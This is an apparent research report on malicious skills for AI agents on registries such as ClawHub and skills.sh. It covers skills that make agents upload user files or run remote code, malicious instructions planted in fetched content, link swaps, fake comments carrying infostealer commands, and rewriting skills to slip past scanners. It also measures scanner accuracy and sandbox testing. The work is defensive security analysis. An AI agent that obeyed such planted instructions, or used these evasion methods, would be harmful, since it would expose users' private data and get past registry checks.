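After publication, ClawHub rescans all active skills daily, according to OpenClaw's announcement of its partnership with VirusTotal. ClawHub packs each skill into an archive and computes the archive's hash. If VirusTotal has already analysed an archive with that hash, it returns the existing verdict. Otherwise it analyses the files with a set of tools that includes a language model. ClawHub blocks malicious skills and puts a warning on suspicious ones.

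A daily scan works well for package updates because changed files have a new hash, which triggers a new analysis. Such a scan would have checked the Paperclip setup guide within a day of the change, but the scanner would still have had to flag the command as harmful. Rescanning unchanged files can also help if VirusTotal has since added information about the malware.

Swapping the content behind a link leaves the skill's files and their hash unchanged. It is unclear from the announcement whether the daily scan repeats the analysis or looks up the old verdict, but either result would be based on the same files. The model can flag that a skill downloads and runs outside code, which would be a useful warning from the first day, but it would not detect when that code changed. OpenClaw itself calls the scanning "not a silver bullet".

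Attackers have already used ClawHub's comments, which VirusTotal's scan of skill packages does not cover. In February 2026, someone posted fake troubleshooting tips as comments under popular, legitimate skills (Help Net Security, *Fake troubleshooting tip on ClawHub leads to infostealer infection*, 2026). The tips contained an encoded command that installed Atomic Stealer, the program used in ClawHavoc. A user could therefore find the malicious command on the page of a skill that VirusTotal had correctly marked as clean.

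A registry could extend the daily scan to linked pages, but it would have to tell harmful edits from the many innocent ones. An attacker's server could also recognise the scanner and send it the original page. The scan would still make link swaps harder, particularly if it ran from addresses the attacker could not easily identify.

### Removal from the registry

Removing a skill from a registry prevents new installations from that listing but does not delete copies that users already have, whether the skill turned harmful through an update or a link. Zenity warned that copies of the Paperclip instructions might remain in other repositories, in skill indexes and on users' machines, and TechRadar reports that users have to delete them by hand. A registry could notify users, but only if it knew who had installed the skill.

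Malicious skills can also reappear after a registry removes them. ClawHub took down a malicious skill named clawhub on 3 February 2026, and Snyk soon found a variant on the registry, clawdhub1, that already had nearly 100 installations. In their June snapshot, Jia and colleagues found copies of malicious skills from the same publisher in someone else's repository, where other skills could depend on them. They traced reported malicious skills to 194 skills in all, 26 of them connected only through a dependency.

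Shutting down the remote address can work better than removing the skill. Every installed copy of AIR's skill pointed to one domain, so disabling that domain would have cut off all of them at once. The Paperclip setup guide also fetched its malware from a single server. On 30 July the attacker moved part of the operation to a new address, but copies installed earlier still contained the old one. The shutdown has to last, because if the domain's registration lapses, whoever buys it will control what the remaining copies receive.

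## Why do classifiers that look for malicious intent miss these skills?

A scanner can give a skill the wrong verdict even if nothing changes after the review. Many scanners are classifiers, which take a skill package as input and assign it to a category such as benign or malicious. For a fetch-and-relay skill, the facts that determine the right category may not be in the package at all. The argument has three premises:

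1. A classifier receives only the text and code in the package.
2. Whether a relay is harmful depends on who controls the address, what private data the agent has when it runs, and what the reply contains.
3. The package need not include any of these facts.

If the premises hold, the same package can be harmless when used in one situation and harmful in another, but the classifier's only input is the package. It therefore gives the same verdict in both situations and must be wrong in one of them. A more capable model given the same input would have the same problem.

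A classifier can still rely on how common malicious skills are. Suppose 1,000 skills contain the same ordinary-looking upload step and one of them sends the file to a thief. Reviewers have confirmed roughly that share of skills as malicious on large registries. Passing all 1,000 produces one error, while blocking them all produces 999, so a classifier tuned to make few mistakes will pass them all, including the malicious one.

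The argument applies only to skills with ordinary wording. ClawHavoc's fake prerequisites looked different from a normal setup guide, and an instruction to hide something from the user is suspicious wherever the data goes. Classifiers can learn to recognise both.

### Intent and harm

"Malicious" describes what an author wanted, which is a different question from whether a skill can cause damage. Yang and colleagues separate the two in the grid they used to relabel skills from earlier studies:

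| Author's intent | Can cause harm | No harm identified |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | Malicious |
| Uncertain | Suspicious | Suspicious |
| Legitimate | Risky | Benign |

Harm affects a skill's label only when the developer's intent is legitimate. A skill designed to steal passwords is labeled malicious even if it fails. If a well-meant skill exposes passwords, it is labeled risky.

When Yang and colleagues measured scanners' accuracy, they left out the 54 of their 350 relabelled skills that were risky or suspicious, because most scanners have no separate verdicts for those categories. This was a reasonable way to get clear answers, but many fetch-and-relay skills belong in those two categories, so a scanner's score on the remaining skills is weak evidence of how well it handles relays.

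### The CSV example

Yang and colleagues' spreadsheet skill, described earlier, has the agent upload the user's CSV file (a table saved as plain text) for "validation". In their example the upload is an attack, but other circumstances would call for other verdicts:

| Stated purpose | Who controls the address | Contents of the file | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise CSV files | The skill's author, who collects the files | Customer records | Malicious |
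| Summarise CSV files | Someone the reviewer cannot identify | Customer records | Suspicious |
| Summarise CSV files for a company's staff | The company, which checks all its files this way | The company's customer records | Benign |
| Summarise CSV files and validate them with a named service | The named service | Public weather readings | Benign |
| Summarise CSV files and validate them with a named service | The named service | Medical records the user may not share | Risky |
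| Summarise CSV files and validate them with a named service | An impostor with a similar domain name | Customer records | Malicious |

Some of these packages differ by a few words or by the characters in the address. But an address does not identify its owner, so a classifier needs outside knowledge to use the difference.

The verdict can also change when the package and the address stay the same. Suppose the company in the third row publishes its skill on a public registry without much thought. An employee who uses the skill sends customer records to their employer, as intended. An outsider who installs it sends their own customers' records to a company they have no dealings with. The skill is benign for the employee and risky for the outsider, though its author meant no harm to either.

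Schmotz and colleagues tested agents on the same upload under policies that either authorised or forbade it. They argue that better models and input filters cannot solve the problem on their own, because whether an upload is acceptable depends on what information the agent can reach and what task it is doing.

### Checking who controls the address

Many scanners examine only the skill's package, as the first premise assumes, but a reviewer can look beyond it. Etteib and colleagues designed their detector for a monitor that receives only the skill's files and has to allow or block the skill in under a second. A registry has more time and can also examine the publisher's account, the source repository and the reputation of any linked domain.

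ClawHub already uses some of this information. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports the registry's automated verdicts on 67,453 skills. The registry called 206 of them malicious, including 50 that none of its three scanners had flagged. For those 50, the final review relied on each skill's origin, its metadata and the registry's moderation records. Context can therefore change a verdict, but the 50 may include mistakes, since a language model made nearly all these decisions and the published labels are not human judgments.

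Reputation checks work best on addresses that have already been used to cause harm. VirusTotal, for example, compares links with lists of known bad domains. Such checks can miss a newly registered domain because it has no history, or a legitimate site that an attacker has just broken into because its history is good. Checking who owned the linked domain could have exposed AIR's design skill, since the domain did not belong to Google.

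*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026) tested whether a skill's surrounding code repository can help rule out false alarms. The study randomly sampled 2,887 skill-repository pairs from skills that both Cisco's scanner and a language model had rated high risk. A model then compared each skill with the repository's documentation and code, and only 15 pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two researchers independently reviewed 18 of the repositories and judged all of them benign.

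The result suggests that many alarming skills make sense as part of a larger project, but it is weaker evidence that the remaining skills are safe. The sample excluded ClawHub, where attackers had published hundreds of malicious skills, because its listings lacked the repository context the method needs. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can write the documentation and code the model relies on. The Paperclip clones included a copy of the real project's source code, so they might well have passed this test.

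A skill's owner can also change. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose registry listings pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories, which a stranger could have taken over by registering the old account names. One of these skills had 2,032 downloads. After a takeover, a reviewer who had correctly identified the original owner would have been wrong about who controlled the skill.

Looking outside the package helps less with the other two facts. A scanner can find a script that reads a CSV file, but it cannot determine whether a future user's file will contain weather readings or salaries. It can also fetch a reply during the review, but the reply may differ when a user runs the skill.

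### When the description and the behaviour differ

If a skill's description promises a summary and its instructions send the file away, a reviewer can see the mismatch without knowing who owns the address. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, automated this comparison. They defined 29 capabilities, such as reading a file or sending data over the network, and compiled two sets for each skill:

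- *D* is the set of capabilities that the skill's description and other metadata declare.
- *A* is the set of capabilities that its code and instructions use.

The difference *A* \ *D* contains the undeclared capabilities. For a skill that "summarises CSV files", *D* contains only reading a file, while *A* contains reading a file and sending data over the network. Sending data over the network is therefore in *A* \ *D*, and the method would report it.

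Wu and colleagues applied the method to 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry and found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of them. They counted both capabilities that a skill used without declaring and capabilities that it declared but never used. Using rules and a language model, they attributed 81.1% of 163,754 mismatches to developers' oversights and 18.9% to hostile intent. These are percentages of mismatches, not of skills. Because the model inferred intent from the package, the split is least reliable where the package is ambiguous.

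A mismatch between a skill's description and its behavior is often visible, but it is poor evidence of malice because careless descriptions are common. Koc and colleagues give the example of a skill for controlling Roku televisions, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer. It could also accept commands through the messaging service Telegram, which its documentation did not properly disclose. ClawHub rated the skill suspicious, although it was genuine.

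An attacker can avoid a mismatch by declaring the upload. If the CSV skill's description says it "summarises CSV files and validates them online", sending data is in both *A* and *D*, so *A* \ *D* is empty, but the file still goes to the same person. Wu and colleagues exclude threats that originate outside the package from their method's scope, and the recipient's identity often can't be determined from the package.

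The recipient matters just as much when a skill sends credentials. Yang and colleagues describe clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for its user. A scanner blocked it for sending an API key over the network, but the skill was sending the key to the company that had issued it, to log the user in. Sending the same key to anyone else could have been theft.

### High exposure with a benign verdict

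Pandey and colleagues scored intent and exposure separately in their sample of 6,309 listings. They labeled a listing suspicious if its intent score was at least 0.50 and malicious if it was at least 0.70. They scored exposure from zero to ten, based on what the skill can reach and on features that extend its reach, such as autonomy and memory.

| Verdict on intent | Low exposure | Medium | High | Critical |
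|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 3,658 | 1,007 | 745 | 561 |
| Suspicious | 0 | 23 | 75 | 34 |
| Malicious | 0 | 0 | 52 | 154 |

At the top two levels of exposure, 1,306 listings had a benign verdict and 315 had a suspicious or malicious one, so a registry that blocked every flagged listing would still offer about four fifths of these skills.

To check for mistaken benign verdicts, reviewers read every file in 140 randomly selected listings that had been judged benign, and found no threats. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 2.1% of the 5,971 listings judged benign, or roughly 125, contain a missed threat. Even if all 125 were among the 1,306 highly exposed listings, more than 90% of that group would not be malicious.

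Most exposure therefore does not come from hidden malice, at least not of a kind that a careful reader can find in the files. The reviewers were also reading packages, so if a skill uploaded data to an unfamiliar but plausible address, they might not have been able to tell who received it. Metano Labs, where three of the five authors work, built and runs the scanner, and no outside party evaluated it. But the gap between 1,306 and 315 is wide enough that moderate errors would not change which number is larger.

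"Benign" is probably the correct verdict on intent for most of the 1,306 listings, but it doesn't mean they are safe to install. Koc and colleagues describe a skill called granola that copies a user's meeting notes to local files, using the login token from the user's desktop app. ClawHub rated it clean, while SkillSpector, a scanner made by NVIDIA, gave it a risk score of 100. Both results are defensible, because the skill does what its author promised but also handles private notes and a token that someone could misuse.

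Even a "Data Exfiltration" warning is weak evidence of malicious intent. SkillSpector gave this warning to 1,196 of the skills that ClawHub labeled clean (2.9%) and 996 of those it labeled suspicious (3.9%). Koc and colleagues explain that many skills send data for a disclosed purpose, such as delivering email summaries to a channel the user has chosen.

### Warnings about exposure

One response is to stop guessing at the author's intent and report what could go wrong. Snyk does this in some of the audits that skills.sh displays beside its listings. Two of its warnings apply directly to fetch-and-relay instructions:

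- **W011, third-party content exposure:** the agent reads material that outsiders can write, so someone could plant instructions in it.
- **W012, unverifiable external dependency:** the skill uses a URL at run time whose content could control the agent.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who developed the underlying categories at Snyk, write that these categories "flag risk exposure rather than malicious intent". A scanner can often flag this exposure without knowing who owns the URL, because the instruction to fetch it is in the package. This avoids much of the problem with judging intent.

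Snyk's *curl-md* (2026) audits a skill that fetches web pages for an agent to read. Snyk issued warnings and rated the skill medium risk, without accusing its author. Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026) audited the skill in the same minute and rated it safe, though it too reported that the skill was susceptible to indirect prompt injection, had access to a shell and did not clean the fetched text. The two companies largely agreed about what the skill could do, but a user who looked only at the ratings would have thought they disagreed.

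Both Snyk warnings concern what an agent receives. The CSV skill's upload would not trigger W011 unless the agent also read the service's reply, so outgoing data needs a separate check. *SkillSecurer* proposes a broader test that does not depend on finding intent. It reports anything in a package that could plausibly take the agent beyond the skill's stated functions, its declared capabilities or what the user has authorised. This would cover the undeclared CSV upload. But the package does not show what the user has authorised, so the detector has to make assumptions about that.

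### The cost of warning about useful skills

Skills that people have good reason to install also get exposure warnings, and the clearest cases are security tools. Snyk's *code-security* (2026) warns about a skill that checks software for known vulnerabilities, because the tools it runs, including one of Snyk's own, download vulnerability reports from public sources. Snyk's *vulnerability-scanning* (2026) warns about a workflow that downloads and runs code from outside repositories, including one of Snyk's. Snyk's *data-capture-sdk* (2026) warns about a skill for Scandit's software that fetches Scandit's own product list from GitHub.

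These alarms point to real weaknesses. The vulnerability-scanning skill's workflow refers to the current state of a repository's main branch, so whoever controls that repository can change what runs. The skill's author could remove much of the risk by pinning an exact version. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also manually reviewed the weaknesses their scanner reported in non-malicious skills and found that they were real.

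The harder problem is that the warnings do not separate small risks from large ones clearly enough. Snyk's *skill* (2026) describes a skill that reads other people's SKILL.md files from the web and uses them to plan the agent's next actions. A hostile file could therefore influence the agent directly. Snyk rated the skill medium, the same as the other four:

| Skill | What it fetches | Warnings | Snyk's risk score | Rating |
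|---|---|---|---|---|
| curl-md | Any public web page | W011 and W012 | 0.90 for each | Medium |
| skill | Other people's skill files and web pages | W011 and W012 | 0.90 for each | Medium |
| vulnerability-scanning | Code from outside repositories | W012 | 0.80 | Medium |
| data-capture-sdk | Scandit's product data | W012 | 0.80 | Medium |
| code-security | Vulnerability reports and package data | W011 | 0.70 | Medium |

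The scores vary a little, but users have to open the full audit to see them. Even there, Scandit's product list gets the same score as code that runs automatically.

A registry also cannot use these warnings as grounds for removal. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' scan of ClawHub, about 705 skills took in third-party content, and the team confirmed only about 41 (6%) as malicious. The true share was probably higher, since they did not check every flagged skill, but blocking all 705 would have removed many useful tools.

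People also get used to security and permission warnings, according to evidence cited by Pandey and colleagues, who doubt that repeated warnings at installation would be enough. In Koc and colleagues' data, SkillSpector reported a concern about 32.7% of the skills that ClawHub rated clean. Someone who regularly installs skills would soon learn that harm doesn't usually follow a warning.

A registry could focus its review on dangerous combinations of capabilities. Pandey and colleagues recommend looking closely at skills that have both credentials and network access, or all three parts of the lethal trifecta. They consider these groups small enough to read by hand, which is true in their sample. But if the trifecta is as common across ClawHub as it was in that sample, ClawHub has about 8,500 such skills and would need a large review team or a narrower filter.

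Warnings could also prompt reviewers for facts missing from the package. Pandey and colleagues sketch a profile for an imaginary skill that uploads reports. It lists the skill's capabilities, the evidence for each, and what the reviewer should check: how sensitive the report is, what the access token permits and whether the destination is authorised. A user or company can often answer these questions when a scanner cannot. For the CSV skill, an employee could recognise their company's server, while an outsider would have a reason to stop.

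Nobody has yet tested whether such profiles lead to better decisions, and a busy user may skip the questions. A profile of one skill could also miss an attack split across several skills that each look harmless.

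## How accurate are the scanners that registries use?

Many malicious skills contain evidence in their files, such as ClawHavoc's fake prerequisites, and a good scanner should find it. Scanners can miss malicious skills or raise false alarms on benign ones. A scanner that flagged everything would miss nothing, so judging a scanner's accuracy requires both its miss rate and its false alarm rate.

### Three designs

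The simplest scanners apply fixed rules. They search a skill's files for known patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it, and most finish within seconds. Hybrid scanners add a language model, which can also assess instructions written in prose. Auditing agents give a model tools to open and search the skill's files, and the model then reviews its findings before reporting them. Yang and colleagues list which registries use which scanners:

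| Registry | Scanner | Design |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Its own moderation engine | Fixed rules |
| ClawHub | SkillSpector, from NVIDIA | Rules plus a language model |
| ClawHub | AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | Auditing agent |
| SkillMD | skill-scanner, from Cisco | Rules plus a language model |
| SkillMD | SkillSpector | Rules plus a language model |
| SkillMD | Its own SkillMD Review | Fixed rules |
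| skills.sh | Snyk Agent Scan, Socket and Gen Agent Trust Hub | Hosted services that outsiders cannot inspect |
| SkillsMP and skills.rest | None | |

Koc and colleagues describe how ClawHub scanned skills in May 2026. VirusTotal, the rule engine and SkillSpector passed their findings to a language model, which gave the final verdict. SkillSpector's findings could not block a skill by themselves. The three scanners rarely flagged the same skills, partly because they look for different things. Only 0.69% of the registry's skills were flagged by all three, and 81.9% of the skills with any flag had just one. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub called malicious, mostly because of malware in their files, while SkillSpector flagged 14.

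### Six scanners on the same skills

Yang and colleagues tested the four scanners in the table that have public source code and a usable blocking rule: ClawHub's engine, SkillSpector, AI-Infra-Guard and skill-scanner. They also tested two community tools that had done well elsewhere, skillscan-security and skill-vetter. The first uses fixed rules, and the second is itself a skill that guides Claude Code through a security review.

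The test set had 886 malicious and 591 benign skills in seven datasets. The two registry collections that the researchers had relabelled supplied 243 of the malicious skills and 53 of the benign ones, and other researchers had built the rest for testing. The paper's abstract gives a total of 1,147 skills, which is probably a misprint for 1,477, since the two counts and the results for each scanner all add up to that number.

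The researchers ran each scanner that needs a language model with three models: Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The scanners report results in different ways, so the researchers defined what counted as blocking a skill for each one. The table shows each scanner with the model that gave it the best overall score.

| Scanner | What counted as blocking | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills flagged |
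|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's engine | Verdict of "malicious" | 92.6% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | A match with a blocking rule, or a risk score of 70 | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| skill-scanner, rules only | Any finding rated high or critical | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | The same | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | Advice not to install | 48.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | The same | 5.8% | 22.2% |
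| AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4 | Safety score of 60 or less out of 100 | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | Advice not to install | 7.0% | 6.3% |

Skill-vetter was the best scanner overall, but no registry uses it for its own checks. Cisco's skill-scanner was the best that a registry uses. It missed fewer malicious skills than skill-vetter but flagged almost three times as many benign ones.

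Adding a model to skill-scanner greatly reduced its misses but increased its false alarms, because the model can only add findings or raise their severity, not remove findings. SkillSpector has a model review the findings and discard those it cannot confirm. With Qwen3.6 as the model, this review cut false alarms to 7.0%, but the scanner then missed 31% of the malicious skills.

Spending more did not improve accuracy. With Qwen3.6, skill-vetter cost about a tenth of a cent per skill. With GPT-5.4, it cost 51 cents per skill and flagged 31% of the benign skills. At those prices, scanning the 85,130 skills that Yang and colleagues collected from ClawHub would cost about $100 with Qwen3.6 or $43,000 with GPT-5.4.

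Individual verdicts are also unstable, which the averages don't show. AI-Infra-Guard caught 73% of the malicious skills in Liu and colleagues' registry collection with Qwen3.6 and under 10% with DeepSeek. Even with the same model, its verdict changed at least once in three runs for 64% of the skills in that collection, and SkillSpector's changed for 57%. Two registries that each scan a skill once can therefore get different verdicts, even if they use the same scanner and model.

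### Why scanners pass a harmful step they have found

Yang and colleagues read the reports and logs behind the scanners' mistakes. When scanners that used only rules missed an attack, it was usually because no rule matched it. Scanners with a language model identified the harmful step in 64% to 90% of their misses, depending on the scanner, but then rated it as minor or dismissed it.

For example, the skill project-init downloads and runs an attacker's code at the start of every session. The skill-vetter report flagged the unverified download and recommended removing it or checking the code, but it did not recommend against installing the skill, so the skill passed with the download still in place.

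Skill-vetter most often dismissed attacks on the grounds that the package contained no executable code, which accounted for 92 of its 177 misses. Some of those skills included instructions for the user to run a script from outside the package. This reasoning is especially bad for fetch-and-relay instructions, since the harmful part may never be in the package. AI-Infra-Guard dismissed 90 findings for similar reasons and another 120, including some risks in external components, as outside its scope.

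Stricter severity ratings would not solve the problem. In one case, skillscan-security flagged an upload of customer data as undeclared network access, which it rates as medium severity, and let the skill through. It gave the same warning to 48.3% of the malicious skills and 29.3% of the benign ones, so blocking every skill with that warning would reject many benign skills.

False alarms came mostly from ordinary operations that attackers also use. Of the 2,790 false alarms the researchers classified, 36% involved access to credentials or local files, often just to log in to the skill's own service, and another 9% involved installing software or running remote code. For example, SkillSpector flagged the official installation command for SDKMAN, a tool for managing programming software, because someone could compromise the download site.

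Some of these errors are useful warnings. About 40 findings concerned skills that follow outside text, such as comments on a code change or downloaded rules. Yang and colleagues counted them as errors because the skills' developers meant no harm, so a scanner could score badly in this test for correctly warning that a skill is exposed to outside text.

### What better instructions gained

The researchers then added two passages to skill-vetter's instructions. The first was an instruction not to dismiss an attack because the package had no code, the harm came later, or the user could repair the skill. The second listed innocent explanations for suspicious features. They tested the new version on skills they had not used before, with three datasets and three models.

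F1, a score that combines misses and false alarms, improved in eight of the nine combinations, by up to 22.7 percentage points. False alarms fell most with GPT-5.4 on MalSkillBench, from 66 to 9 out of 150 benign skills. Misses there fell from 11 to 6 out of 150.

The exception was Qwen3.6 on the SkillSafetyBench dataset, where the original skill-vetter missed about 109 of 154 malicious skills and the revised one missed 114. The same scanner and model missed only 7.0% in the main test, so the miss rate depends heavily on which attacks a test includes.

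The new instructions may also make skill-vetter more lenient towards relays. They do not count a transfer as theft if the task requires it, and they call for evidence of unauthorised disclosure, including its recipient or purpose. The package may not contain that evidence for the CSV upload discussed earlier.

### Warnings on nearly half of ClawHub

Yang and colleagues also collected the audit reports that ClawHub publishes beside its listings. These included usable results from SkillSpector for 84,560 skills and from AI-Infra-Guard for 83,473.

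| Result of the audit | SkillSpector | AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| At least one finding rated low or above | 91.4% | 55.2% |
| At least one finding rated high or above | 50.4% | 28.0% |
| Advice not to install | 45.8% | Gives no such advice |

SkillSpector therefore advised against installing about 38,700 skills. If the malicious share is the 0.16% that Liu and colleagues confirmed on other registries, about 135 of all the skills are malicious. Even if SkillSpector flagged every one, only about one in 290 of its warnings would concern a malicious skill, though many of the other warnings may point to real exposure.

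The 45.8% is also at least twice SkillSpector's false-alarm rate in the main test, whichever of the three models it used. ClawHub may run SkillSpector with different settings, but the gap suggests that the benign skills in the test were easier to clear than the ones people publish.

### How often an alert is right

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious, and scans them with skill-vetter at its best measured rates:

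- It misses 7.0% of the 160 malicious skills, so it catches about 149 and passes 11.
- It flags 6.3% of the 99,840 benign skills, which is about 6,290.
- The registry gets about 6,440 alerts, and 149 of them (2.3%) are right.

If *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are right is *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]. In Yang and colleagues' test set, where 60% of the skills were malicious, 96% of skill-vetter's alerts were right. Only *p* differs between the two cases.

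Malicious skills have been more common at times. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 627 confirmed malicious skills among the 66,157 on ClawHub on 20 April 2026, or 0.95%. The table also includes two shares from early February, one from Koi's audit of ClawHub and one from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' scan of ClawHub and skills.sh.

| Share of skills that are malicious | Basis | skill-vetter's alerts that are right | skill-scanner's alerts that are right |
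|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | Liu and colleagues | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| 0.95% | Zhao and colleagues | 12% | 5% |
| 1.9% | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 22% | 9% |
| 11.9% | Koi's first audit | 67% | 42% |

Blocking every skill that skill-vetter flags might be defensible during an attack like ClawHavoc. In quieter times, when 0.16% of skills are malicious, the same policy would remove about 42 benign skills for each malicious one. For half of its alerts to be correct under those conditions, skill-vetter's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 6.3% to about 0.15%.

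The scan would still be useful. About one in 8,400 of the skills it passed would be malicious, compared with one in 625 before the scan. Reviewers would also have 6,440 alerts to check instead of 100,000 skills, though at ten minutes each the alerts would take one reviewer about six months.

Zhao and colleagues' detector flagged 2,473 of the 66,157 skills they scanned, and test runs followed by human review confirmed 627 of those alerts, about a quarter. But two publishers had produced 552 of the 627. Without those two, only about 4% of the alerts were right. A registry could have found most of the 552 by checking the publishers' other skills once it had caught a few.

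### The same scanner in other tests

The calculation assumes that the error rates hold outside the test, but other studies suggest they do not. Several studies have tested Cisco's skill-scanner with a language model, including Zhao and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLLITE*, and *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026).

| Study | Benign skills | Model | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills flagged |
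|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 591 | Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | 4,000 | GPT-5.4-mini | 7.3% | 37% |
| Ou and colleagues | The same 4,000 | Gemma 4, a small model | 9.3% | 46% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 117 | Average of five | 10.3% | about 53% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 60 | One model | 15% | 67% |

The miss rates are fairly close, but the false-alarm rates differ almost fourfold. The choice of benign skills probably explains much of that difference. Guo and colleagues used the most downloaded skills on ClawHub, and popular tools often need logins, shell commands and network access. A registry should expect a false-alarm rate closer to theirs than to the 17.8% in Yang and colleagues' test. If 0.16% of skills were malicious, only 0.4% of alerts would be correct at Guo and colleagues' rates.

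Guo and colleagues also tested two services whose workings outsiders can't examine. Snyk Agent Scan, which skills.sh uses, missed 71% of 3,944 malicious skills and flagged 2% of the benign ones. VirusTotal missed 78% and flagged only four of 4,000 benign skills. That last figure understates how often VirusTotal flags benign skills, because the ones tested had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

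Most of the malicious skills in that benchmark were generated for it, but 703 came from registries. VirusTotal caught 88% of those and Snyk caught 77%, because most of them installed known types of malware. VirusTotal caught 99% of the malware installers but only 3 of the 18 skills that mainly sent out data. A clean VirusTotal result is therefore good evidence that a skill does not install known malware, but weak evidence that it keeps the user's files private.

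### Newer detectors

Researchers have tried several ways to lower both rates. Zhao and colleagues translate a skill's prose into simple program statements, so that "read this file and upload it" becomes one statement that reads and another that sends. They combine these statements with the skill's scripts in a single graph and trace where sensitive data goes. This suits attacks split between text and code, such as the PowerPoint backup script described earlier. They use fixed rules to decide whether a path is dangerous, so the result depends less on a model's judgement.

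Ou and colleagues designed SkillLite to run on a company's own computers, without sending code to an outside provider. It uses rules to collect suspicious behaviour, and a small model to infer the skill's purpose and assess whether that purpose justifies the behaviour. SkillLite raised few false alarms in every test, but missed 26% of the malicious skills in Liu and colleagues' registry collection. Some of those misses may be correct verdicts, since Yang and colleagues reclassified 34 of the 157 skills as benign.

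Other detectors learn from labelled examples. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined 13 public collections into *MaliciousSkillBench*, a benchmark of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills, and trained simple classifiers on the words in each SKILL.md file. The best one wrongly flagged 9% of benign test skills when they came from the same collections as its training data, but 62% when they came from other collections. It had apparently learned to classify unfamiliar writing styles as malicious.

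Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScreen*, trained a small language model on the same benchmark and set it to catch 99% of malicious skills. At that catch rate, it raised fewer false alarms than the alternatives they tested, but it too did much worse on new collections. One of these contained pairs of skills that differed only in their commands, where the benign version checked disk space and the malicious one deleted files. SkillScreen flagged both versions every time. GPT-5.5, without special training, flagged none of the benign versions, but at its normal setting it caught only 43% of malicious skills across the new collections.

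*SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that uses rules and statistics but no language model. It caught 93% of the attacks that sent out data, 42% of prompt injections, 28% of attacks that used a remote script and none of the 11 that destroyed files with ordinary commands. The high rate for data theft came from tracing credentials through code to a network request, so it is little evidence of how well the detector would catch an upload described only in prose.

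| Detector | Test | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 234 skills, average of five models | 4.8% | about 24% |
| Ou and colleagues | MalSkillBench | 13.2% | 5.1% |
| Ou and colleagues | Liu and colleagues' registry collection | 26.3% | 4.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, word classifier | New collections | 4.4% | 62.4% |
| Huang and colleagues | New kinds of attack | 1%, by design | 22.6% |
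| Huang and colleagues | New collections | 1%, by design | 50.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | 2,266 skills | 37.6% | about 5% |

None of these detectors comes close to the 0.15% false-alarm rate that a large registry would need for half its alerts to be correct. They may do better on real registries than on test sets full of difficult cases. Chen and colleagues' detector flagged only 1.75% of 138,133 SKILL.md files from public repositories. But when the researchers read the highest-scoring files, most were legitimate security tools.

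The miss rates also come largely from attacks that were not designed to evade the particular scanner. Deliberately disguised packages get past most static scanners, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*. This is one reason to run a skill in isolation and watch what it does.

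## Can a test run in a sandbox reveal a harmful skill?

A test run means installing a skill on an isolated machine, called a sandbox, giving an agent a job that uses the skill, and recording what happens. Security researchers call this detonation. For the spreadsheet skill that uploads files for "validation", a test run might go like this:

1. The tester starts a disposable container with an agent in it and installs the skill.
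2. The tester plants bait, such as a spreadsheet of invented customers and some fake access keys in the folders where people usually keep real ones.
3. The tester asks the agent to summarise the spreadsheet. Zhao and colleagues phrase such tasks as ordinary user requests, since a request that mentioned an attack might put the agent on its guard.
4. Monitoring software records the files the agent opens, the programs it starts and the network requests it makes. SandyClaw, a commercial service described in *Trust Me, Import This* (2026), also decrypts the traffic, so the tester can read what the agent sent.
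5. A person, a set of rules or a second model judges the record. If the invented customers turn up in a request to an unknown address, the tester has direct evidence that the skill sends files out.

An attacker can word an upload instruction in many ways, but the agent still has to open the file and make a network connection, which a test run can observe. Lan and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Runtime Skill Audit* by rewriting 20 malicious skills over several rounds, each time keeping the version that looked most innocent to static scanners, which read a skill's files without running it. Two such scanners went from catching all 20 to catching none within two rounds. Lan and Xiao's test runs still caught 19 or 20. The comparison favours test runs, because nobody rewrote the skills to evade them.

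Testers disagree about whether to count a skill as harmful when the agent refuses to carry out a harmful step. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) calls a skill malicious only if the log contains a concrete trace of harmful behaviour. Lan and Xiao also count a skill as harmful if the agent found the harmful code and declined to run it. Counting refusals catches more attacks, but it relies partly on the agent's reading of files that an attacker can disguise.

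### Confirming cases with planted credentials

Liu and colleagues planted fake API keys and fake SSH keys (used to log in to remote computers) to confirm their 157 malicious skills. They ran each candidate skill three to five times, with inputs written by a language model to represent typical, unusual and adversarial use. A skill went to human review if it sent a fake key to an outside address, contacted an undocumented domain, unpacked hidden code or unexpectedly sought administrator rights.

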